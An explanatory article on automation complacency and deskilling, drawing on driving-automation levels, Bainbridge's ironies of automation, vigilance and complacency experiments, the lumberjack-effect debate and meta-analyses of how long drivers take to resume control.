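# Deskilling and automation complacency: why people who rely on automated decisions are slow to regain control

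## What goes wrong when a person must take over from a machine?

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its chance of failure warrants, usually because it has worked well so far. Deskilling means losing a skill because a machine now does the task. Both can arise wherever a machine does the routine work while a person stands by to correct it or take over. Pilots and plant operators have worked this way for decades, and drivers, doctors and programmers increasingly do. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, worry that the person on standby will react late or badly on the rare occasions when the machine fails.

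### A stopped van on the motorway

Suppose a car has driven itself along a motorway for an hour, keeping its lane and its distance from the traffic, and the driver has had nothing to do. Then a broken-down van appears in the lane ahead. The software does not recognise it as an obstacle, and the car carries on without slowing.

Real crashes resemble this. *智能辅助驾驶不是自动驾驶* ("Driver assistance is not automated driving"; *Economic Daily* 经济日报, 2026) describes a Chinese court judgment on a crash in March 2025. A man whose tyre had burst pulled over and walked about 50 metres back along the road to set out a warning triangle. A car with its driver-assistance system switched on hit and killed him. The court found that the system could not recognise or avoid stationary obstacles on the road, and convicted the driver.

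To prevent such a crash, the driver has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and then do it. The sequence closely matches "observe, orient, decide, act", a loop that a US Air Force colonel devised and that Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits* uses to discuss drivers and automated cars. Each step takes time, and the driver avoids harm only if

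time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time budget.

The time budget runs from the first sign of trouble to the harm. That sign may be an alert from the car or the hazard coming into view.

A driver may have very little time to take over. If the van first becomes visible from 150 metres away, for example, a car travelling at 110 km/h will reach it in 4.9 seconds. Hard braking on a dry road needs roughly 67 metres, which the car would otherwise cover in 2.2 seconds. That leaves about 2.7 seconds for the driver to notice the van, understand that the car is not going to stop, decide to brake and get a foot onto the pedal. A driver who spends two of those seconds finishing a text message will almost certainly hit the van.

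Drivers who are watching the road can also fail to take over in time. *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars* (The Irish Times, 2024) describes a test-track study of Volvo Cars employees by Mikael Ljung Aust, a driver-behaviour specialist at the company. Alerts kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but almost 30 per cent of them let the car crash into an object. In interviews afterwards, they said they had seen the crash coming but had trusted the car to deal with it until it was too late. Their delay was therefore in deciding to act, after they had noticed the object. The percentage may not carry over to the public on real roads, because Volvo employees on a closed track may trust a Volvo more.

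### Who is supposed to be watching?

How much warning a driver can expect depends on the kind of automation. The usual classification comes from *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), a standard that the engineering association SAE International publishes jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. It has six levels. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a summary by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, puts them in terms of who drives and who monitors:

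| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | Gives warnings or momentary emergency help | Drive and watch the road |
| 1: driver assistance | Steers, or controls speed | Drive and watch the road |
| 2: partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road at all times, ready to correct the car |
| 3: conditional automation | Drives and watches the road | Stay available and take over on request |
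| 4: high automation | Drives, within limited areas | Nothing while the system is on |
| 5: full automation | Drives on all roads in all conditions | Nothing while the system is on |

The car in the motorway example is at Level 2. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, an explainer from the car industry's US trade body, describes the Level 2 driver as always ready to take control, "with or without warning". If the software has missed the van, it gives no warning. The time available to react starts running when the van becomes visible, and only the driver can notice that this has happened.

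At Level 3 the car is supposed to detect its own limits and issue a take-over request, a signal for a person to resume control. The joint standard calls the person in the driving seat a "fallback-ready user". If that user does not respond, the car may resort to a cruder measure, such as stopping in its lane. At Level 4 no passenger has to take over. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) explains this level using Waymo's driverless taxis, the best-known example.

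Most of the driving automation that people own is Level 2. According to *Economic Daily*, more than 70 per cent of new passenger cars in China have it, while the country's first Level 3 models are on trial in designated areas. NHTSA lists Level 3 as "not widely available" to American buyers.

A level describes the role that the design assigns to the person, which may differ from what the person does. Under the joint standard, a driver who stops monitoring the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver, even while neglecting it. So the driver of a Level 2 car can behave as if it were at Level 4.

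### Two causes of delay

A driver may be slow to take over for two quite different reasons.

One problem is a loss of attention. A driver supervising an automated car checks the road less and less, and so loses situation awareness, the knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Researchers call a supervisor in this state "out of the loop". It can develop within minutes or hours, but the driver keeps the skill of driving and, after a little time to look around, will drive as well as before.

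A second problem is deskilling, which takes months or years. A deskilled person can be alert and see the whole situation, yet still respond slowly or clumsily. A related problem is never-skilling, in which a person never acquires the skill because a machine did the work that would have given them practice.

If a supervisor who is fully alert and fully informed is still slow to take over, the cause is a lack of skill. In practice the causes of delay overlap, because noticing a fault can itself take skill. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, write that deskilled pilots are often slower to detect anomalies and less prepared to take manual control.

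Lost attention and lost skill are different practical problems, because an alarm can bring back a wandering driver's attention but cannot restore a skill that has faded over several years. Many writers treat the two as one. *The digital scalpel* (2026), a paper on surgical innovation, obscures the difference by defining automation complacency as a progressive decline of manual skill and situational awareness together.

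A third term, automation bias, means following a machine's advice, or failing to act because the machine gave none, when other available information shows that the machine is wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) calls the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. It also uses "automation bias" more loosely, for any reliance on automation beyond what its abilities justify. The narrower sense is more useful for diagnosis. In the Volvo study, the drivers who crashed were watching the road and saw the object, but they failed to act because the car had not reacted. This is an error of omission, although the newspaper account presents it as a case of complacency.

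### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how these problems fit together. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She argues that the designer may regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. This is an "arbitrary collection of tasks", and the designer may have given little thought to helping the operator do them. The two main tasks are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

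People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments, dating back to Mackworth's in 1950, as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators will not check equipment that has long worked acceptably. Requiring them to keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without paying attention to them.

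Even an operator who monitors attentively cannot check the computer's decisions in real time, because the plant installed it to make certain decisions faster and better than the operator, using more information. The operator can only judge whether those decisions look broadly acceptable, and it is unclear why someone whose judgement was not good enough to make them should be able to approve them.

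An operator who only monitors a process gets no practice at controlling it. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator can move a process smoothly from one steady level to another with very few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when, so a once-experienced operator who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". When they take over, they may set the process swinging and then struggle to tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own corrections.

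Knowledge also fades, because people more easily recall what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The term for this problem, never-skilling, became common in medicine decades later.

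When a machine fails, something unusual is probably happening, so standard actions may not work. The operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation has made the extra skill unlikely. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who controlled a process manually would sometimes come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over at once has no time to do this and must act on minimal information.

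Bainbridge concludes that whether a person can handle a failure depends on the time available, which applies directly to cars. If a process can safely be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, manual shutdown is feasible. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic, and if nobody can build a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built. Between these extremes, an operator may gain time by using responses practised on a realistic simulator. The failure in the motorway example develops in seconds, yet at Level 2 a person must respond to it.

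The 1983 paper bases its argument on scattered studies and does not test its own claims, some of which apply to driving better than others. The half-hour limit comes from tasks in which almost nothing happens, whereas a motorway offers plenty to look at. The point about practice depends on how often operators have to intervene, since Bainbridge notes that those who deal with frequent alarms get a good deal of experience during normal work. The most reliable systems, which rarely need a person, may therefore require the most spending on training. The best evidence on whether skills fade in this way comes from pilots.

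### How the car became the standard example

The idea reached cars from industry and aviation. Tesla compared Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, to the systems that airline pilots use. The *Scientific American* article used that comparison to argue that Tesla could learn from what NASA already knew about pilots. It borrowed the phrase "on the loop" from Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who studies automation. The phrase describes a person who supervises an automated process and intervenes only occasionally, and so is neither fully in the loop nor out of it.

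The comparison spread from cars to other automated decisions, and medicine took it up early. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019), a frequently cited paper on the safety of medical AI, brought the vocabulary of complacency and bias to clinical AI. It explains that clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. The paper is sometimes suggested as the origin of the comparison, but it mentions autonomous driving only in passing, as an application of AI, and does not compare the clinician to a driver taking back the wheel.

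Two other pieces from the same year connect medicine more closely to driving. Yu and Kohane (2019), in *Framing the challenges of artificial intelligence in medicine*, open with a fatal Tesla crash in Florida. They are mainly concerned with software that meets a situation its designers did not foresee, but they also ask how well a person can stay vigilant while overseeing it. Challen, the lead author of the joint paper, made the link explicit a few months later in *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), writing that clinicians show the same automation bias that researchers had found in aviation and autonomous vehicles, and that people generally assume the clinician will take control when the machine errs. Challen found limited evidence of deskilling, and thought it more apparent that people who train with decision support never learn to work without it. The source for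 that last point was a paper about drivers.

By 2024, Kahn and colleagues had considered Tesla drivers alongside airline pilots and missile-defence crews to draw lessons for AI as a whole. The Irish Times column had also warned that anyone building "co-pilots" for coders and doctors should note the trouble with half-automated cars.

The analogy has limits. A driver who looks up can see the van, and the harm follows within seconds. A doctor reading a scan that the software has wrongly marked as normal may have plenty of time, but nothing alerts them to the error. Never noticing it is a greater danger than responding too late. Ong and colleagues, who compare medicine with aviation, add that patients vary in ways that standardised aircraft do not. They also point out that pilots may not use an aircraft's automatic landing system beyond its certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, while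 generative AI has no comparable limits.

Evidence from hospitals is also thin. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a literature review, found that studies rarely raised deskilling or out-of-the-loop problems and had not systematically followed clinicians over time to see whether either developed.

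## Why do people stop watching a machine that usually works?

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching an uneventful display goes back to a wartime problem with radar. Allied airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for the blips of German U-boats. According to *Workload Transition*, a book from the US National Academies, the men were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. Undetected submarines went on to attack Allied shipping. The Royal Air Force asked a psychologist, Norman Mackworth, to investigate.

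### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth (1948) built a laboratory version of the radar watch, known as the clock test. A pointer moved round a blank dial in small steps, one a second, and occasionally made a double step. Volunteers watched the dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw one. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour, about 26 per cent in the second, and only slightly more after that. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement.

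Researchers disagree about why people stop watching. Some think the task is so dull that the mind wanders. Others think that continuous watching is hard work and uses up a limited supply of attention. A simulator study of drivers in a partially automated car gives some support to the second view. Over 40 minutes, the drivers became worse at spotting hazards that the automation might mishandle. They did worse still when the researchers made the monitoring more demanding, and they reported high workload and stress. If watching is itself tiring, telling people to concentrate harder may not help for long, whether they are monitoring a car or checking an AI agent's actions for hours.

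The vigilance decrement is only part of the explanation. Mackworth's volunteers had to find every signal themselves, whereas a person supervising an automated system has a machine that finds most of them, and usually has other things to do.

### The experiment that measured complacency

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tests what happens when a machine does most of the watching, and describes its results as the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, gives the set-up in detail.

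Twenty-four adults worked on a simple flight simulation with three tasks on the screen at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level, and monitored four gauges for temperature and pressure. Each gauge's pointer normally wavered around the middle of its scale, and a shift away from the middle meant a malfunction. There were sixteen malfunctions every ten minutes.

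A computer monitored the gauges. When it detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds from the start of the fault to notice the pointer and press the right key. The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, since the gauges were automated. They also warned participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

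Half the participants had a computer whose reliability never changed. The other half had one whose reliability switched every ten minutes.

| Type of automation | Malfunctions the computer caught, out of 16 | Malfunctions left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 (56.25%) | 7 |
| Variable reliability | 14 and 9 in alternate ten-minute blocks | 2 and 7 in alternate blocks |

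Each person did four half-hour sessions. In the first ten minutes, the constant-automation and variable-automation groups did not differ significantly in how many of the computer's failures they caught. In every later ten-minute block, the variable group caught significantly more. After the fourth block, that group was catching over 80 per cent, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers shut the automation off to imitate a catastrophic failure. The constant group improved but did not catch up with the variable group.

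Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this result from psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". People form a view of a device when they first use it, and every later encounter that goes the same way reinforces that view. Participants whose automation kept changing had less chance to settle on a view of it.

The researchers also considered other explanations. People with variable automation did not take longer to respond, so they had not traded speed for accuracy. Both groups had been equally good at spotting malfunctions by hand. The people who caught more failures did no worse on the joystick and fuel tasks, so they had apparently not neglected them.

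The number of failures does not explain the difference either. Participants had seven failures to catch every ten minutes with low constant reliability and two with high constant reliability, yet their detection rates were not significantly different. Participants with variable automation had an in-between number, 4.5 on average. The machine's unchanging performance seems to have mattered instead. The comparison of low and high constant reliability is less secure than the main result, because it involves only six people at each level, and an experiment that small could easily miss a real difference.

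The effect disappeared when people had nothing else to do. The 1993 paper reported two experiments with 40 participants in all, and in the second, monitoring the gauges was the only task. People then caught the computer's failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or variable. Evidently they could see the failures, and missed them in the main experiment because they were busy with the joystick and the fuel. Working with a fallible machine does not always make people inattentive. In an earlier simulation of air traffic control, some people had a computer aid that usually spotted conflicts between aircraft. They were no worse at catching the conflicts it missed than people with no aid.

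A Level 2 driver who only watches the road is like the participants with a single task. The vigilance decrement still applies, but the driver has no competing work. On a real motorway, however, the automation frees the driver to take up a second task, such as reading messages. Drivers often choose this competing work themselves, whereas participants in the experiment were assigned it, and nobody has told drivers to check the gauges every few seconds.

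The laboratory machine was much less reliable than a commercial product. It missed at least one malfunction in eight, and participants had practised for only ten minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could still limit performance with automation that was 99 to 100 per cent reliable, but they did not test this. A person using a machine that reliable might go weeks without seeing it fail.

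### Complacency as a shift of attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the experiments that followed and argued that complacency depends mainly on how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks cannot attend fully to all of them. A joystick needs constant correction, and neglecting it has an immediate, visible effect. Neglecting an automated gauge usually has no effect, because the computer deals with the fault, so people shift their attention to the manual work.

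When a person skips a check and nothing goes wrong, skipping the next one seems more reasonable. Noticing a failure can interrupt this pattern, but a more reliable machine gives the person fewer failures to notice. The person may stop checking without ever deciding to, and may still sincerely say that checking is important.

This account also fits the finding that complacency appears only when people have other tasks to do. Someone whose only task is monitoring can trust the machine and still watch it, so believing that the machine will not fail is probably not enough to cause complacency.

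Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and novices, and found that simple practice with the system did not remove it. They similarly concluded that automation bias affected experts and novices, individuals and teams, and that neither training nor instructions reliably prevented it. A warning had achieved little in the gauge experiment, whose participants knew that the computer would miss some faults and that catching them was their job. Practice may fail because most practice with a reliable machine consists of watching it work, which is the experience that produces complacency. As a remedy, researchers have tried a different kind of training that deliberately exposes people to failures.

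The review treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects of the same shift in attention. People who follow a wrong recommendation have often not looked at the information that contradicts it. But some do look at it and follow the recommendation anyway, so where people look cannot fully explain the error.

### Looking without understanding

The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three separate levels, so a supervisor can see what is happening without knowing what it means or what is likely to happen next.

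Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's consulting firm, give a possible example, the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 on its approach to Strasbourg. The crew may have set the autopilot to descend at 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At a typical approach speed of 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 800 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have been descending about four times too fast. A pilot who made this mistake could read the number on the panel correctly and still not know what the aircraft was about to do.

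Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this kind of loss directly in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a course of action. The amount of automation ranged from none, through advice that participants could accept or reject, to a system that decided by itself. Then the expert system failed, and participants had to decide unaided.

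Participants who had low situation awareness were slower to decide after the failure. Those working under full automation could still report the basic facts, but they understood less well what those facts meant for the decision. If they had stopped looking, they would have lost the facts too. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a change from active to passive processing. A person choosing a route has to compare distances, hazards and delays, and learns how they fit together by doing so. A person who watches a computer choose can take in the same information without comparing it.

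A person supervising a machine may be slow to take over, even when looking at the right place, because they have stopped reasoning about the task and have to start again when the machine fails. A camera that checks a driver's eyes will not detect that the driver has stopped reasoning.

A spell of automation does not always have this effect. In a separate experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had people do the joystick, gauge and fuel tasks manually for ten minutes, give one task to the computer for ten minutes, and then take it back. Over four such cycles, they found no significant loss of performance when people resumed manual control. Participants did monitor the automated task poorly. Asked afterwards about small deviations in it, they reported 50 per cent of those in the joystick task, 40 per cent of those on the gauges and only 25 per cent of those in the fuel task. But taking back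 control was much easier than it would be after a sudden failure, because the handover came on a regular schedule, with nothing wrong, and participants did not have to work out what had happened before acting.

### Does more automation make failure worse?

If active involvement keeps people aware, then the more a machine does, the worse its supervisor should cope when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues set out its predictions in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), where "DOA" means degree of automation. For example, a more automated system for helping surgeons find their way around the body should make them faster and more accurate while it works. But if it fails or gives a wrong position, their performance should suffer more than it would with a less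 automated one.

Wickens and colleagues tested the prediction in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it took over more of the work at a given stage, or took over a later stage. The stages were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, for instance, software might flag an abnormal symptom, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and control the pump that delivers the drug.

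The original experiments rarely reported effect sizes in a comparable form, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment, giving two conditions different ranks only if they differed significantly. It then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. A value of +1 means that every increase in automation went with a higher score, and −1 means that every increase went with a lower one.

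| Measure | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

As predicted, more automation went, on average, with better routine performance and less work, but with lower awareness and worse performance after a breakdown. The individual results were mixed, though. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, showed no relationship in four and rose in two. One of those two was *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and David Kaber, so even Endsley's own results are not consistent. Because the meta-analysis used ranks, it shows whether people tended to do worse, but not how many seconds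 they lost or how many more errors they made.

Its most striking result concerned the step from helping a person understand a situation to choosing what to do about it. Six experiments compared systems on either side of that step, but only two, both from the same research group in Berlin, contributed to the correlation with performance after a breakdown. That correlation was −0.90, far stronger than the overall figure. It suggests that a system can safely do much of the analysis if it leaves the choice to the person, which would be an important guide for designers. The idea is plausible and fits what Endsley and Kiris found, but two experiments are too few to establish it.

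The participants are another weakness. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used people other than students. In those four they found little support for the lumberjack effect:

- Military personnel planning routes for drones, which was outside their expertise, performed worse with more automation even while it worked.
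- In a futuristic task for other military personnel, the degree of automation made no consistent difference to performance or awareness.
- Air traffic controllers showed no relationship on any measure.
- Airline pilots in a realistic simulator performed better with more automation while it worked.

These results are weaker evidence against the effect than they seem. The meta-analysis cites the experiment with airline pilots as support for the effect, because the pilots performed better with more automation while it worked and worse when it failed. Of the other three experiments, only the one with air traffic controllers was included in the average for performance after a breakdown.

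Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that designers can rank real systems from less automated to more automated. They cite a US Federal Aviation Administration report on airlines that had based their policies on a fixed scale of automation levels. Several dropped the scale after trying it in service, because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions on and off in different combinations. A cockpit with only the autopilot on, for example, is neither more nor less automated than one with only the automatic throttle on.

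*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the effect on experts, using licensed nuclear power plant crews in a full-scale control-room simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Their situation awareness rose as automation increased, the opposite of the prediction. The researchers did not find the expected effects on workload or on how crews dealt with failures.

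Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect. The computer support guided operators through tests of the plant's pressure relief system, and it kept working throughout, even when a valve did not close. In a car, this would be like a tyre bursting while the steering assistance works normally. The support might well make a crew better at handling a broken valve, but the disputed prediction is about what the crew does when the support itself stops or is wrong.

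The awareness test was also unusual because it asked operators which plant measurements were important at a given moment. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open or closed, which they need to know to respond. Wickens and colleagues added that each condition had only eight crews, which may be too few to reveal a difference. The operators' own ratings of being out of the loop followed the pattern that the lumberjack effect predicts.

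The objection about the valve is the strongest of these, but the nuclear result still matters in practice. If plant equipment fails more often than the software that guides the crew, an aid that improves awareness of the plant may be worth having even if its own rare failures are harder to handle. The simulator study is also not the only one. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) trace their doubts to a series of nuclear simulator experiments that began in 1997, most of them at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway.

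Experts such as pilots and plant operators may also differ from students because they can learn the conditions in which their equipment tends to go wrong, and can watch it more closely then. Most experiments hide this difference because failures in the laboratory usually come at random, so participants can learn only how often the machine fails. The lumberjack effect is reasonably well supported for novices doing simplified tasks, but Wickens and colleagues accept that its strength in real workplaces is an open question.

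### Is complacency a real cause?

All this assumes that people who miss a failure were checking too little. Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued in *Attention and Complacency* that researchers had not shown this. Someone monitoring several things should check each one only as often as necessary, which for a reliable machine is not often. Even a person who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures that happen while they are looking elsewhere. In the gauge experiment, malfunctions lasted ten seconds. A participant who looked at the gauges every 20 seconds would have caught only half of the malfunctions that the computer missed, even if that was the best schedule.

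A simple model shows how the best schedule depends on reliability. Suppose that each check costs *c* in attention taken from other work, that failures occur at an average rate of λ per second, and that an unnoticed failure does harm at a rate of *h* per second. A person who checks every *T* seconds leaves a failure unnoticed for *T*/2 seconds on average. The total cost per second is therefore

*c*/*T* + λ*hT*/2,

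which is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c*/λ*h*).

If failures become a hundred times rarer, the best interval between checks becomes ten times longer. It is therefore sensible to check a machine less often as it proves reliable, and a person becomes complacent only when they wait longer between checks than the best interval.

The gauge experiment partly answers Moray and Inagaki. People with variable automation caught many more failures and did just as well at their other tasks. This suggests that people with constant automation were checking less than they should, since they could probably have checked more with little or no harm to their other tasks. They also failed to adjust to how reliable their machine was. Those with the less reliable version had much more reason to look at the gauges, yet they did not catch a significantly larger share of its failures.

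This falls short of proof. The researchers counted the failures that people caught but did not measure how often they looked at the gauges. They had also told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and fuel, so people neglected the gauges partly because they were following instructions. People who have seen a machine's reliability change also have good reason to watch it more closely, since it may soon get worse.

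Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human Factors and Folk Models*, made a more basic objection, which is that calling a missed fault complacency renames it without explaining it. If an investigator says a pilot missed a fault because of complacency, the only evidence that the pilot was complacent is that they missed the fault. No evidence could prove such an explanation wrong, because every missed failure counts in its favour.

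Parasuraman and colleagues called complacency a poorly defined term. They quote the definition NASA used to classify reports of aviation incidents, "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption". This definition is difficult to apply because the assumption that everything was working will always look unjustified after an accident. Pilots made the same assumption on the thousands of flights when the equipment did work, and nobody called them complacent.

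"Self-satisfaction" also sounds like a character flaw, so the word puts the blame on the operator. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) see this kind of blame as a habit of their whole field, which they say has treated people as unreliable machine parts since the 1950s. They argue that systems often work only because people vary what they do to make up for poor design. In one of their examples, new monitoring equipment did not show anaesthetic teams rapid changes in blood pressure in a usable way, so the staff went through an elaborate set-up procedure before every operation to get the display they needed. Researchers who look at operators only when they miss something will overlook this work and the designer's part in making it necessary.

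The objection about blame is a good reason for care in accident reports, but it does not show that the behaviour is imaginary. In the gauge experiment, the kind of automation people were assigned changed how many failures they caught. This was presumably not because the more self-satisfied people were all using the constant version. This suggests that design produces complacency, and the designer may be more responsible for it than the operator.

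The best reply to the charge of circularity is to measure checking separately from its result. A researcher first works out how often a person ought to check, given the machine's reliability, the consequences of a missed failure and the demands of the person's other tasks, and then records how often they do check. Complacency then means checking less often than that standard, whether or not the person misses a failure, so a claim that someone was complacent can turn out to be false.

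Few studies compare people's rate of checking with an optimal rate. The gauge experiment did not, and neither did any of the six measures that the 2014 meta-analysis combined. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) came closer in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*. They gave participants a computer aid for diagnosing faults, worked out which readings would confirm each diagnosis, and recorded how many of those readings people looked at. This standard is still open to Moray and Inagaki's objection, since fully verifying every diagnosis from a reliable aid may take more time than it is worth.

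For drivers the standard is easier to set, because a look at the road helps only if it comes before it is too late to brake. Suppose that after a hazard appears, the driver has *B* seconds in which looking up still leaves time to brake, and that the driver looks up briefly every *T* seconds, where *T* is longer than *B*. The chance of looking up in time is then *B*/*T*. Halving *T* doubles both this chance and the effort of looking, so if one look is worth the effort, the driver should look at least once every *B* seconds. In the motorway example, the driver had about 2.7 seconds in all. Most of that time goes on understanding and responding, so *B* is at most a second or two, and the driver has to watch the road almost continuously, as the rules for Level 2 require.

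## How long does a driver need to take back control?

In the motorway example, the driver had about 2.7 seconds to notice the van, realise that the car was not going to stop, and start braking. Researchers have timed many drivers in similar situations, mostly in simulators. Typically the simulated car drives itself while the participant watches the road, reads or sends text messages. Then the car gives an alert or an obstacle appears, and the researchers measure the take-over time, which is how long the participant takes to brake, steer or press a button.

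*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 of these studies, with 4,556 participants in all. The studies reported 520 average take-over times, each for one group of drivers under one set of conditions. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, almost exactly the time the driver in the example had.

The average time drivers needed to take back control ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across experiments, because the tasks were very different. In one of the quickest experiments, participants braked an average of 0.87 seconds after a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. In the slowest, they had a 60-second countdown and took over about a third of the way through.

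At 70 mph, the speed limit on British motorways, a car covers 31.3 metres every second. In 2.72 seconds it travels about 85 metres before the driver does anything to slow it, and hard braking takes roughly another 70 metres, for a total stopping distance of about 155 metres.

### What makes drivers slower?

Many of the studies compared two conditions, such as driving with and without a device in the hand, and Zhang and colleagues averaged the differences. The last column below converts each average into the distance a car covers in that time at 70 mph.

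| Condition | Change in average take-over time | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s | +42 m |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | +42 m |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | +37 m |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | +15 m |
| Looking at something other than the road, hands free | +0.29 s | +9 m |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s | −17 m |
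| Receiving a take-over request instead of none | −0.58 s | −18 m |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s | −31 m |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | −44 m |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of signal each come from five or fewer studies, so they are less reliable than the others.

On these figures, a driver holding a phone would need nearly 200 metres to stop. Much of the delay is physical. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and understand the alert. It is more certain that holding a device slows drivers than by how much. Using a statistical model that accounts for several conditions at once, Zhang and colleagues estimate that holding the device adds 0.56 seconds, or about 18 metres, for a driver who is already looking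 at a screen when an urgent alert comes.

A later meta-analysis of 42 papers, *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), found a similar pattern. Tasks that occupied the eyes and mind lengthened take-over time, and tasks that also occupied the hands lengthened it more. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect from tasks that were only auditory or mentally demanding. A hands-free phone call can still be unsafe, because a driver may respond just as quickly but badly.

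Age made no consistent difference to takeover time, even in studies that compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older drivers react more slowly in simple tests, but they may be more cautious and take over promptly even when they could wait.

Drivers with a larger time budget take longer to respond because they use the time to check their mirrors or adjust their seating position. Take-over time therefore depends on what drivers choose to do as well as what they are able to do. The average was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency. The overall figure of 2.72 seconds partly reflects how much time the researchers gave drivers.

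Drivers' choice of how quickly to respond is clearest when nothing is wrong. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes an experiment in which the car prompted drivers to resume control in non-critical conditions. The 26 participants, who had been either reading a newspaper or monitoring the system, took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The slowest driver could probably have acted much faster in an emergency, but a car that returns control for a routine motorway exit has to allow for drivers who take their time.

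### Why 2.72 seconds is not a safe allowance

If a car gave every driver the average take-over time, a large share would respond too late. Crashes depend mainly on the slowest responses, which an average of group averages does not show. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that take-over times are typically skewed, with a minority of drivers taking much longer than the rest.

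Take-over times also vary more between drivers when the average is longer. Across 397 sets of conditions, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the average take-over time and its standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ. So conditions that slow drivers down on average tend to delay the slowest drivers even more.

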